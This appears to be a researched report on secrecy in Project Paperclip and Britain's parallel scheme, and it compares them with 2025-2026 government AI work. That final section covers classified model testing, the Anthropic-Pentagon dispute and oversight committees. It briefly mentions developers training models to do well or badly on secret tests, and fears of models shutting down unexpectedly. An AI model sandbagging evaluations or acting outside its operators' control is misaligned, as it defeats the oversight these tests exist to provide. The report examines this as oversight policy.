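By December 1946, more Americans opposed the programme than supported it. A Gallup poll asked whether it was a good idea to bring over a thousand German scientists "who used to work for the Nazis", and ten people called it a bad idea for every seven who called it a good one. Hall (2016) reports the poll for comparison with Britain in *British Exploitation of German Science and Technology from War to Post-War, 1943-1948*, and finds that Americans had little objection to short-term military use of a few experts, but disliked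 the idea of their staying and, even more, of their becoming citizens.

The poll's wording shows how much the public knew. The number in the question matches the ceiling Truman had approved in September, so that figure had probably become public. But the question described the plan as something people had "suggested", when Truman had already approved it and the first recruits had been in the country for more than a year.

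Hall writes that American newspapers focused on the men, calling them "the former pets of Hitler", and that much of the opposition faded as the Cold War hardened. Scientists were still uneasy in 1948, when an article in Physics Today described the international contest for German science as having "roused qualms in many thoughtful minds". The publicity doesn't seem to have changed the exclusion rule or who applied it. Opponents knew roughly how many Germans were coming, but they couldn't point to a case in which officials had broken the rule, because the evidence was in the dossiers.

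### Did Congress get a report?

No regular report to Congress has been found, but this is weak evidence that there was none. The National Archives' description of the JIOA's records does not mention one, and neither does Hunt's chapter on the programme's first year or the memorandum by the staff of the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments. All three rely mainly on executive branch files. A hearing or private briefing might be recorded only in the records of Congress, and the places to look would be those of the committees on military spending, the armed services and immigration.

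Funding shortages suggest that Paperclip had no budget line of its own. Hagood's office had no funds for its share of the work, and the Navy could not afford to employ the scientists it wanted to bring over for private industry. Without a separate budget line, members of Congress would have had no occasion to vote on the programme or question it. This is an inference, since the services could have put the money in a general research budget and explained it to a committee.

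Members of Congress could certainly have read about the programme in the newspapers. They are much less likely to have known how the exclusion rule worked. The policy paper that contained it did not come out in full until 1975, and the JIOA hid the exceptions it made in practice even from the State and Justice Departments.

A better-informed Congress might not have been stricter. The congressmen who pressured General Clay in 1948 wanted the war crimes trials to end, and an annual list of recruits with Nazi records might have given them another reason to call the whole subject out of date. But an informed Congress could have dropped the rule openly if it wanted to, and the JIOA's officers would then have had less reason to get around it.

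### Walter Schreiber

Press coverage did drive out one recruit, Walter Schreiber, who fled to Argentina in 1952 after a newspaper column described his part in experiments on concentration camp prisoners. Because of the column, the State Department also had to explain publicly how he had entered the country without a visa.

Kurt Blome had needed a visa the year before, but Schreiber travelled without one, so no consul had the chance to object. The first effective objection came from a journalist, after Schreiber had arrived.

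Press exposure of Schreiber was a limited success. He went to Argentina instead of standing trial, and the JIOA sent a new team of recruiters to Germany that same year. A columnist could expose one man at a time, and only after learning his name and his past. The public usually knew neither, because officials had refused to publish the names since 1945.

Of the dossiers that the National Archives singles out, two others concern men who left under suspicion. Georg Rickhey went back to Germany for trial in 1947 after censors read a colleague's letter, and Rudolph left in 1984 after a Justice Department investigation. The three men were exposed in very different ways, the first and last 37 years apart, so exposure seems unlikely to have been a reliable check.

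### Was Britain more open?

Britain ran a similar scheme and told its legislature more. The idea came from the Americans, who told the British Chiefs of Staff in June 1945 that they planned to use German scientists in the war against Japan. The British intelligence committee and the Home Office both objected to copying the plan, arguing that the Germans would learn defence secrets. Hall thinks fear of being left behind settled the argument. Charles Ellis, the War Office's scientific adviser, was sure the Americans would go ahead and asked, "could we afford not to adopt the same policy?"

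The Cabinet's Defence Committee, chaired by the prime minister, Clement Attlee, approved the employment of Germans on defence work on 31 August 1945. Attlee therefore agreed before the scheme began, whereas Truman approved the enlarged Paperclip a year after the first arrivals. A separate panel for civilian industry, led by the physicist Sir Charles Darwin, had members from the Treasury, the Home Office, the security services and the ministries of labour and health, among others. Unlike the JIOA, it included several departments that had no laboratories to staff and would have to deal with any trouble the recruits caused.

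Stafford Cripps, the minister responsible for trade, announced the scheme to the House of Commons on 19 December 1945. According to Hansard (1945), the official record of Parliament, the recruits would be few and of the highest grade, would come for six months at first, and would never do work that a British subject could do equally well. They also had to be "politically unobjectionable", so Parliament knew the rough terms of the political test within four months.

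In March 1946 Arthur Lewis, a Labour MP, asked Cripps whether he was satisfied that all the recruits were anti-Nazis, and asked him to publish their names, qualifications and political histories. Cripps repeated the phrase "politically unobjectionable" but did not say whether they were anti-Nazis. He refused to publish the details, saying that publication would be neither practicable nor "desirable in the public interest" (Hansard (1946)).

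Six days earlier the Lord Chancellor, Lord Jowitt, had more or less answered it in the House of Lords. He said he was "willing to risk their being Nazis" provided they could teach the British something new, and "I think they probably are". In Hansard (1946) he is answering a peer who was worried about jobs, although Hall presents the remark as a reply to Lord Vansittart's criticism of employing politically questionable Germans. Vansittart, who had called the debate, closed it without mentioning the remark. Nobody in the chamber took up this senior minister's admission that the announced test probably meant little.

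Officials already knew that the test was vague. The departments used the term "convinced Nazi" among themselves, but in November 1945 a representative of the Ministry of Aircraft Production wrote that "exactly what this means no-one appeared to know". Hermann Treutler, a fuel expert who came to work in Britain, still believed that the Germans were the master race and that the British belonged to it too. Hall calls this an extreme case.

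Later answers were accurate but narrow. When an MP asked in November 1946 how many German technicians had moved to Britain since the occupation began, the minister counted only the 63 brought "for employment", leaving out people who came only for interrogation (Hansard (1946)). In May 1947 the Defence Committee agreed to let private firms employ recruits directly, although Cripps had promised that they would be "servants of the State". The Commons learned about direct contracts on 31 July, in a written reply to another question from Lewis (Hansard (1947)).

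Publicity had more effect on jobs and housing than on vetting. When 23 submarine experts arrived at the port of Barrow in January 1946, the Daily Mail put them on its front page. Its reporter found their gates open and heard laughter from inside the house. Local groups protested about the comfortable lodgings, so the town's MP visited and reported that the men had coconut matting on the floor and did most of their own housework. Coverage soon faded. Officials had expected such complaints, and the Board of Trade briefed the head of the trade union federation so that local branches could explain the scheme to workers. The government also sent officials to the factories to assure workers that no jobs would be lost and that none of the Germans was pro-Nazi.

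The vetting did not become stricter, and the limit on civilian recruits rose from 200 to 500 in 1947. Hall argues that the government used publicity to head off criticism, and used secrecy, as in Cripps's reply to Lewis, to protect the scheme from moral objections.

### What the two governments disclosed

| Subject | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| That the scheme existed | War Department announcement, October 1945 | Statement to Parliament, December 1945 |
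| Number of recruits | 130, in February 1946 | 63 in employment, in November 1946 |
| Rule on Nazis | Full policy paper not public until 1975 | "Politically unobjectionable", December 1945 |
| Names and political records | Withheld | Withheld, after a request in Parliament |
| How officials applied the rule | Not disclosed | Not disclosed, apart from Jowitt's remark |

Even the recruits' names were not consistently kept secret. In March 1946 the Daily Express, a London newspaper, printed a reader's letter complaining that the Americans had von Braun, the most famous recruit, while Britain seemed to be doing nothing with German inventions. Three months later Klaus still could not get a list of the recruits.

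Both governments had a reasonable case for withholding the full list, since the Soviet Union could have used it to decide whom to approach. But either government could have published how many candidates it had turned down under its rule, how many former party members it had accepted and which office had decided, without identifying anyone. In April 1948 Wev privately admitted that most of the scientists had belonged to Nazi organisations. Publishing this would have given away no military secret, and Congress could then have asked what the rule was for.

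## How did the facts come out, and what did the delay cost?

Wev's private admission that most of the scientists had belonged to Nazi organisations took 37 years to reach Congress. Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, repeated it in June 1985 in a short passage on Paperclip in their second report on Nazis in America. By then the JIOA had been closed for 23 years, and the Justice Department had pressed the rocket engineer Arthur Rudolph into leaving the country in 1984.

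### A historian and the auditors

The historian Clarence Lasby published the first full account, *Project Paperclip*, in 1971, four years before the State-War-Navy committee's file on the scientists came out in full and more than a decade before Linda Hunt began publishing from the JIOA's dossiers. Later writers therefore had much better evidence of how officials had treated particular men.

The first official inquiry began in 1977, when the chairman of the House immigration subcommittee asked the General Accounting Office (GAO) whether federal agencies had obstructed investigations of alleged Nazi criminals. The auditors considered 111 people, most of them East European collaborators rather than German scientists. GAO's *Widespread Conspiracy To Obstruct Probes of Alleged Nazi War Criminals Not Supported* (1978) reported that immigration officials had usually made only routine inquiries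 with other agencies. The CIA told the auditors that it had used 22 of the 111 as sources and paid seven of them. It also denied employing anyone "against whom allegations of war crimes were well-founded", according to Jewish Virtual Library's *CIA's Support to the Nazi War Criminal Investigations*. The auditors had limited access to the agencies' records, so they relied largely on what the CIA told them.

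In 1982 the House Judiciary Committee asked the auditors to look again, after a television programme accused agencies of bringing in Nazi war criminals and protecting them. This time no agency refused them a document. But no agency had indexed its files by whether a person had a Nazi past, so the auditors could not draw a sample and had to follow one name to the next. They reviewed 114 people and found twelve immigrants with undesirable or questionable backgrounds. Agencies had helped five of the twelve to immigrate.

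An American intelligence officer wrote in a 1950 cable that the Americans "changed the names of several members of the SD and Abwehr", the SS and military intelligence services, to protect them. By the time the auditors traced the officer, he or she could no longer recall any of it.

Some members of Congress thought the result was poor. Representative Barney Frank told the auditors at a hearing that he had "never been more disappointed with a GAO work product", according to JTA's *Appeals Growing for Establishment of Special Commission*, and said he would propose an independent commission. His disappointment was understandable after a three-year wait, but the committee had asked mainly about programmes to help war criminals immigrate, and the auditors could give only a few pages to the scientists. Those pages did usefully record that the War Department's head of intelligence had listed what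 counted as presumptive evidence against a Paperclip candidate, including joining the Nazi Party before 1933.

### The Office of Special Investigations

The Justice Department created the Office of Special Investigations (OSI) in 1979 to find people who had helped the Nazis persecute others, and to take away their American citizenship and deport them. It replaced an immigration service unit, set up in 1977, that had mishandled several cases. Ruffner's *CIA's First Cases*, a draft chapter of a CIA history, quotes the attorney general, Benjamin Civiletti, as saying that the unit had a "sort of system of non-management".

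The new office also had a better law to work with. Under the immigration law of 1952, the government had found it hard to exclude alleged war criminals. In October 1978 Congress passed an amendment by Representative Elizabeth Holtzman of New York that allowed the government to deport anyone who had taken part in Nazi persecution. Justice Department officials told GAO that they had relied on the amendment in every deportation case the OSI had filed.

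By June 1985 the office had investigated about 500 people and had 26 cases in litigation. Most of these people had entered as refugees and had nothing to do with the JIOA. Rudolph seems to be the only Paperclip specialist the office forced out of the country.

### Arthur Rudolph

Rudolph ran V-2 production at the Mittelwerk, in tunnels near Nordhausen. The Army put the number of deaths among prisoners from the Dora camp at 20,000 or more. Some newspaper reports in the 1980s gave totals as low as 4,000.

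The Americans had most of the evidence against him by the end of 1947. An officer had marked him as a dangerous Nazi when he landed in 1945. He had joined the party in 1931, according to JTA's *Three German Rocket Engineers Said to Have Worked with an Accused Nazi*, which made him presumptively ineligible under the War Department's own list. In 1947 he told investigators that he had attended a hanging of prisoners, the Press Herald reported, citing the OSI's internal history. That year the factory's former secretary, Hannelore Bannasch, named him at the Dachau trial as the likely source of sabotage reports, but nobody charged him.

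Rudolph worked for the Army and then for NASA, which gave him a medal for his part in the moon programme. OSI lawyers first questioned him in 1982. They confronted him with the charge that he had worked thousands of slave labourers to death, and in 1983 Bannasch confirmed her old testimony in a sworn statement. That year Rudolph signed an agreement with the Justice Department to leave the United States and give up his citizenship in return for not being prosecuted. The University of Alabama in Huntsville's *United States Reactions* explains that he feared a trial could lead to his deportation and the loss of his pension.

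Rudolph left in March 1984, renounced his citizenship at the American consulate in Hamburg and kept his pension. The Justice Department did not announce the agreement until October. *Did U.S. Cast Blind Eye to Nazi's Past?*, a 1984 newspaper article in the CIA's files, said the news hit Huntsville, the Alabama city where the rocket team had settled, "like a thunderbolt". It also reported that Rudolph had admitted witnessing the hangings.

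His supporters disputed almost everything. A letter to the White House, which the Reagan Library (2023) has released, alleged that Justice Department officials had coerced him into leaving and then broken the agreement by falsely claiming that he had "literally worked thousands of slave laborers to death". The complaint about coercion is weak, since he could have refused the agreement and contested the case in court. The complaint about the accusation is fairer, because the government announced a terrible charge that the agreement had spared it from having to prove to an American judge.

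The evidence was also getting worse. Friedwardt Winterberg, a physicist whom the JIOA had considered for Project 63 in 1959, approached Bannasch after her 1983 statement. She then declared Rudolph innocent and blamed a bad translation for her earlier testimony. Hunt, whose book is available on Exploring Real History, treats this as pressure on a witness, and Winterberg admitted questioning her. An outsider cannot easily tell which version was right, but Bannasch gave the first under oath two years after the events and repeated it under oath in 1983.

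Other defenders relied on the delay. Major General John Medaris, Rudolph's former commander in Huntsville, said he could not "find any justice in bringing those kinds of charges" after thirty-odd years, especially when Rudolph had given the country thirty years of good service. By that argument, hiding a man's record for long enough would be a defence against the charges.

West Germany and Canada reached different conclusions about Rudolph. West German prosecutors did not charge him, and by March 1987 he had his German citizenship back, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Was NASA Rocket Expert Before Leaving U.S*. Canada later refused to admit him, and a Canadian court found him implicated in war crimes. The OSI's director, Neal Sher, said this was no surprise "because the evidence was clear" (JTA's *Scientist Tied to War Crimes Is Denied Entrance to Canada*). An immigration case requires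 less proof than a murder trial, so both governments may have judged the evidence correctly.

### Why did nobody act sooner?

Rudolph's first OSI interview took place in 1982, 35 years after his 1947 interview. The OSI did not exist until 1979, and before then the offices that knew most about him wanted to keep him. The JIOA had apparently vouched for him in its usual words, and immigration officials had no reason to doubt this unless they looked for the original papers.

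The Army had tried the Mittelwerk's staff in 1947, but it also employed Rudolph. Prosecuting him would have meant taking an engineer from the Army's own missile programme, whose officers had already refused to send von Braun to the trial. Until 1978, the government also lacked a law that clearly fitted the case.

The delay also had a benefit. If the Army had acted on the 1947 evidence, the United States would probably have lost Rudolph before he worked on the Saturn V. Some officials, and perhaps many Americans, would have thought keeping him was worth it. But officials never had to make that argument in public, where the prisoners' families could have answered it.

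The OSI had less success with Rudolph's colleagues. In September 1985, The Christian Science Monitor's *Critics doubt latest US version of rocket scientist's wartime role* reported that two more members of the rocket team were under investigation, and that the office was reopening files closed for nearly 40 years. Hunt names two Huntsville engineers under investigation at the time, Guenther Haukohl and Dieter Grau, who are probably the same men. Haukohl had worked under Rudolph, and his unit had up to 700 prisoners. Grau had gone to the factory to find out why rockets were failing, and told a magazine in 1985 that he had reported sabotage by prisoners. Nobody has established whether his report led to hangings, or whether Haukohl had any part in mistreating prisoners.

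The OSI asked to interview both men in November 1985 and March 1986, and their lawyer refused each time. A year later, while the investigations were still open, NASA's centre in Huntsville honoured them at a reception for 83 former Paperclip specialists.

### The spy who ran the JIOA

Hunt, a former CNN reporter, found out much more about the JIOA's own conduct than the auditors had. She used Freedom of Information Act requests and files at the National Archives. Her 1985 article covered the altered records, and her 1991 book disclosed that a man who sold secrets to the Soviet Union had run the JIOA.

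Thompson's *Whalen Begins Selling Secrets to the Soviets*, an Army historian's account, confirms that Lieutenant Colonel William Whalen became the agency's deputy chief in 1957 and was its chief by the time he retired in February 1961. Investigators in the 1950s had found that he was an alcoholic and often in financial trouble, but he kept his top secret clearance. In March 1959 he agreed to sell classified material to Sergei Edemski, a Soviet military attaché who had become a close friend. He continued the arrangement with another Soviet embassy official until 1963 and received about $5,500 in all.

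A Soviet general secretly working for the FBI exposed Whalen. The FBI arrested him in July 1966, and he pleaded guilty to conspiring to obtain defence secrets for the Soviet Union. Prosecutors dropped the more serious charge of espionage, so Hunt is slightly wrong to say he was convicted of it. In 1967 a court sentenced him to fifteen years.

The public heard about Whalen's arrest at once but not about the JIOA. Time's *Espionage* reported in 1966 that he had been assigned to the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A newspaper report of the indictment, preserved by the National Library of New Zealand, also mentioned only the Joint Chiefs. Both reports were accurate, since the JIOA came under the Joint Chiefs, but they did not tell readers that a Soviet agent had been in charge of a programme meant to keep scientists away from the Soviet Union.

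Hunt asks whether Whalen brought in a spy among the recruits or blackmailed some of them about their pasts. Whalen had the opportunity, but she offers no evidence that he did either, and his indictment concerned weapons, troop movements and war plans.

Hunt's claim, in the prologue on Exploring Real History, that Whalen shredded thousands of documents matters more to historians. Thompson does not mention shredding. GAO's auditors had found that papers were missing or destroyed only in exceptional cases, but they were describing all the agencies together. If Hunt is right, nobody can say what the lost papers were about. The main series of dossiers in the National Archives ends in 1958, shortly before Whalen took charge by Hunt's account. This may only reflect how the papers were filed, since others from the office run to 1970.

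### What survives, and who can read it?

The series fills 186 boxes. The archivists' notice says only that von Braun's dossier "was never transferred", not who kept it or whether it still exists. Historians can piece together part of the story from other agencies' files, but without the dossier they cannot see how the JIOA handled its most valuable recruit.

In 1995 the staff of the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments collected papers on Paperclip from the National Archives and the Defense Department. One recruit they looked into, Herbert Gerstner, had been acting director of a physiology institute in Leipzig and later led whole-body radiation experiments on patients at the Air Force's school in Texas. The staff had no document indicating that he had experimented on people in Germany. They suspected that papers still classified might contain more about the recruits, and the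 CIA had been asked to search its files. The staff were writing in April and the committee's final report was due that year, so they had little time to follow this up.

Congress passed the Nazi War Crimes Disclosure Act in 1998, which required agencies to find and release their records on Nazi crimes. According to the National Archives, the working group of officials that oversaw the releases took the broadest view of what was relevant and, where possible, released entire files instead of only the pages on known criminals. Entire files matter for Paperclip because the harmless pages in a dossier can show what officials knew when they wrote the misleading ones.

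The act also covered papers that a search for suspects would have missed. An October 1999 list from the National Archives includes 7,059 pages of files belonging to Samuel Klaus, the State Department's member of the JIOA. The list marks them as of no interest to the OSI, which was looking for people to deport. Klaus's files were more likely to help someone studying how the State Department lost control of the programme.

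The Justice Department was slow to release its own account. The OSI's internal history, which describes how officials got round Truman's order, was complete in 2006. The National Security Archive (2010), a private research group that collects declassified documents, asked for it in November 2009. The department refused, saying it was only a draft, though nobody had revised it in three years. The group sued in May 2010 and got a heavily censored copy that left out opinions Holtzman had already given in public. Former officials then leaked the whole text to the New York Times, which published it that November.

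### How long did each fact take?

| What happened | Year | Public in | Gap in years | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truman approved the larger programme and its rule on Nazis | 1946 | 1975, in full | 29 | Declassified policy papers |
| Rudolph told investigators he had attended a hanging | 1947 | 1984 | 37 | Press reports after he left |
| Wev wrote that most of the scientists had belonged to Nazi organisations | 1948 | 1985 | 37 | GAO |
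| The JIOA had records altered | 1948 | 1985 | 37 | Hunt's article |
| Shute warned that the JIOA could not be trusted | 1951 | 2001 | 50 | Disclosure Act |
| The JIOA's chief sold secrets to the Soviet Union | 1959 | 1991 | 32 | Hunt's book, though his arrest made news in 1966 |
| Recruitment under the programme ended | 1973 | 1991 | 18 | Hunt's book |
| The OSI completed its internal history | 2006 | 2010 | 4 | Lawsuit and leak |

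The date for Shute's letter comes from stamps on the CIA's copy, which also bears the date 2007. Some names in that copy are still blank. Counting from 1950, when the JIOA had Salmon's court finding changed, would shorten the gap for the altered records by two years. The year for Rudolph's admission is when its substance became public, and the 1947 interview itself may have come out later.

People or organisations outside the JIOA had to push for nearly all of these disclosures. Shute's letter took the longest to come out, although it contained nothing about weapons, named no agent whose life was at risk in 2001, and was mainly embarrassing.

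### What could no longer be done?

Von Braun had been dead for two years when the OSI opened. The Air Force named a library after Strughold in 1977, and he died in 1986, a year after Hunt's article and nine years before the radiation committee's staff laid out the problems with his certificate. GAO describes another man, not a Paperclip recruit, who was denounced at the United Nations in 1947 over the massacre of thousands of civilians. The OSI began investigating him in the late 1970s, but he died before it could move to take away his citizenship. Eli Rosenbaum, a later head of the government's Nazi investigations, told The Pennsylvania Gazette (2017) that in these cases investigators were trying to finish before the suspects died.

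Criminal trials were almost impossible. The American military courts in Germany had finished decades earlier, and West German law no longer allowed charges for most wartime crimes short of murder. A murder charge against Rudolph would have depended on proving what he had reported and what he knew would happen as a result. In 1947 the Army had held Rudolph, the main witness and the factory papers that might have settled the question, but the papers had since vanished and the witness had given two opposite accounts.

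Deportation was still possible, but it was a weak substitute for acting earlier. Rudolph had already finished his career, and he went home with his pension. He and others had worked for years under clearances based on misleading files, and Congress had lost the chance to scrutinise the programme while it was still recruiting.

The people who had worked in the tunnels got very little from any of this. The OSI had powers only over the accused, and the auditors' 1985 report made no recommendations. While Rudolph's friends campaigned for him, one of them claimed that the Dora prisoners had been "well fed". Hunt found that this friend had a taped interview from 1971 in which Grau said they "were not well fed at all".

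## What AI work do governments now do in secret?

Linda Hunt needed years of archive work to find out what the JIOA had done with its files. Today's secret AI work is easier to detect because governments buy much of their AI from companies and both sides usually announce the deal. It is much harder to find out what officials do with the AI afterwards.

Governments use commercial AI on classified networks, the closed computer systems that carry secret information. They also test companies' new models under secret rules. They may develop or train models themselves, though there is little public evidence of this.

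### Commercial models on classified networks

In June and July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which make ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Anthropic had a head start in secret work because Claude had been available on a classified network since late 2024 through Palantir, a data company that sells heavily to armed forces and intelligence agencies.

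Emil Michael, the under secretary of defence for research and engineering, said the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model" and called this a mistake (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) mentions these agreements. It accompanies a national security memorandum that Trump signed in June, which replaced one from the Biden administration and told agencies to adopt the most advanced models quickly, from several suppliers.

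The best-known military use of AI is Project Maven, which began in 2017 as an attempt to use software to identify objects in drone footage. Google worked on it but decided in 2018 not to renew its contract, after thousands of employees protested. Palantir now builds the main product, the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence on a digital map for commanders. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling of Palantir's contract to about $1.3 billion.

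All the combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations around the world, were already using Maven by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). That month the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, decided to make it a "program of record", which gives it a stable place in the defence budget. Congress should therefore find Maven's funding easier to follow than Paperclip's, which apparently had no budget line.

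The budget will not show how well Maven works. Michael said in September 2026 that all the Maven work had moved off Anthropic's models months earlier. As evidence that the change had gone well, he said users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster. Neither speed nor popularity shows whether a model identifies targets correctly, and he gave the reporters no test results.

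The military's tools may also be weaker than the announcements suggest. One official told Vincent that work taking four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. The official was describing GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified platform, which could not yet run AI agents, so the comparison may not apply to classified networks.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic wanted its contract to prohibit using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". After months of failed negotiations, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain in March 2026, under two laws. Trump also banned the company's products across the government, and Hegseth ordered military contractors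 to stop doing business with it. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) calls the move unprecedented, and Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business.

Courts have ruled differently on the two designations. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one of them, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked both wider bans. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. The majority took seriously Hegseth's warning of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

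Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, since it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

The Pentagon has a good argument that elected officials, not a supplier, should decide what the armed forces do within the law. The fear of a sudden shutdown is a weaker argument against Anthropic's terms, because commanders can plan around a use that a contract excludes from the start. The fear would be justified if a company could switch off or alter a model later, but the June memorandum separately directs agencies to ensure that nobody can do so without approval.

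By 10 September about 90% of the classified systems had moved to other companies' models, Michael said, and he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its main directive on autonomous weapons, one of the disputed uses, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. The memorandum also told agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

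Anthropic argues that the appeals ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Its competitors have seen what can happen to a company that refuses. The public learned more about the permitted uses of military AI from the dispute than from any announcement, and would not have learned it if the two sides had agreed.

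### Secret tests of new models

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates companies' models before release. It has partnered with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, and in May 2026 it added Google, Microsoft and xAI and renegotiated the older agreements, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

The centre oversees an interagency group called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). Its members include the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Security Agency (NSA), according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. The tests focus on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. The government did not disclose the terms of the agreements, or what it would do if a model had bad results.

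The Energy Department contributes knowledge that companies do not have. Its National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear weapons, began testing Claude in 2024 to see whether it could reveal dangerous nuclear information. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it and the agency had built a filter that separated harmful questions about nuclear technology from harmless ones with about 96% accuracy in early tests. The announcement gave outsiders a figure to question without revealing the government's secret knowledge, but it is only one company's account of one filter.

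The White House has released less about a newer testing scheme, which Trump ordered in June 2026. The order gave the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency) 60 days to create a classified benchmark, or standard set of tests, and a voluntary programme for examining models before release, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The benchmark measures how good a model is at hacking. The order creates no compulsory licence, but the developer of a model that passes a certain threshold would give agencies access for 30 days before a wider release, according to another law firm, DLA Piper (2026).

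According to the law firm Pillsbury, the NSA's director decides which models pass the threshold after consulting other officials. The Commerce Department, which runs the other agreements, only had to be consulted on the design. The NSA probably has the best experts for the job, but it also breaks into foreign networks, so it has its own uses for a model that is good at hacking. The officers who ran Paperclip were in a similar position when they judged the files of men they wanted to hire.

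On 4 August the White House went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies. It had no plans to publish the framework (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*), and it announced no agreement with the companies after the meeting (Campus Technology, 2026, *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*). Critics quoted in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) warned that the government might be quietly deciding which companies got a head start.

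Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but told The Daily Signal that he saw "no good reason to hide how the program works" (*Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*). This seems right, because a developer that knew the test questions could train a model to do well or badly on them, but knowing the procedure would not make that possible. Publishing the procedure would also tell outsiders whether a company can appeal and whether agencies may use a model for their own operations during the 30 days.

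Defenders of the secrecy say the framework is still changing. A Semafor columnist goes further, saying the government isn't hiding much because "there isn't a ball to hide yet". That may well be true, but outsiders can't tell an unfinished programme from a finished one that officials keep secret.

### Do governments build their own models in secret?

American agencies adapt commercial models, and some of that work is secret. The June memorandum directs them to fit commercial and open-source technology to their missions and to build high-security computing facilities for future systems. In the defence act for 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to create a task force on "sandboxes", isolated computing environments for experimenting with AI and training it. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026)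 summarises the provision, and AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1534 ("Digital sandbox environments for artificial intelligence")* (2025) gives April 2026 as the deadline.

Adapting a model can undermine the safety evidence that outsiders have. A company's published safety results describe the model it tested. If an agency retrains that model on secret data, or has the company remove some of its refusals, those results may no longer apply, and any new results would probably be secret.

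Training one of the most capable models from scratch is a much larger undertaking. It takes so many chips and so much electricity that it is hard to hide. The Pentagon also seems to have had no such model of its own in 2026, since it replaced Claude in Maven with models from OpenAI and xAI. It might have one too secret for general use, but this is speculation.

Some people want the American government to run a project to build advanced AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the government would be running a project to build superhuman AI by 2027 or 2028. That November the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at almost all mental work.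 The commission's proposal relied on long-term government contracts with private companies, whereas the wartime Manhattan Project ran its own secret laboratories and almost nobody in Congress knew what the money was for.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang opposed the idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. They argued that China would notice such a project and might sabotage it, and that trying to win a race in secret would make both countries less safe. Their argument depends on the project being hard to hide, which is plausible given the size of the data centres.

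The Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is the closest thing to an official Manhattan Project for AI. The order compared it with the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. But the mission is public, and it aims to speed up scientific research by combining the national laboratories' data and supercomputers with AI, much of it from private companies. The laboratories also do secret work with commercial models. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, where researchers from the three nuclear weapons laboratories could use it.

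None of these steps created a secret state project to build AGI. The June memorandum relies on commercial suppliers, and Congress's main response to the prospect of AGI was to set up a committee.

### The committee for future AI

Congress ordered the Pentagon to establish the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The text of the law, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), gives it a broad mandate. The committee must:

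- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and controlling AI more advanced than any that now exists, including AGI
- forecast how the technology will develop and what rival countries will do with it
- recommend limits that keep human judgement in military decisions, "to the extent practical", and let people override the AI

The law names thirteen committee members by post, all from the Defense Department. They include the deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who lead the committee together, and the second-ranking officers of the armed services. The defence secretary may add representatives from other parts of the department and from innovation centres that work with companies and universities. The law does not give a seat to the State, Energy or Justice Department, whereas the JIOA had Samuel Klaus from the State Department.

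The committee's reporting duty is much better than the JIOA's. The committee must meet at least once every three months, and the deputy secretary must send its findings to Congress's defence committees by 31 January 2027. The report must be unclassified and published, although it may have a secret annex. The committee's authority ends on 31 December 2027 unless Congress renews it. The Pentagon does not seem to have announced that the committee exists or has met, and the report is due in less than two months.

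### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on social media on 4 October 2026 and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. The name follows a September order requiring federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so it does not mean the government has built anything more capable. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report, adds the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the government's personnel office and Michael.

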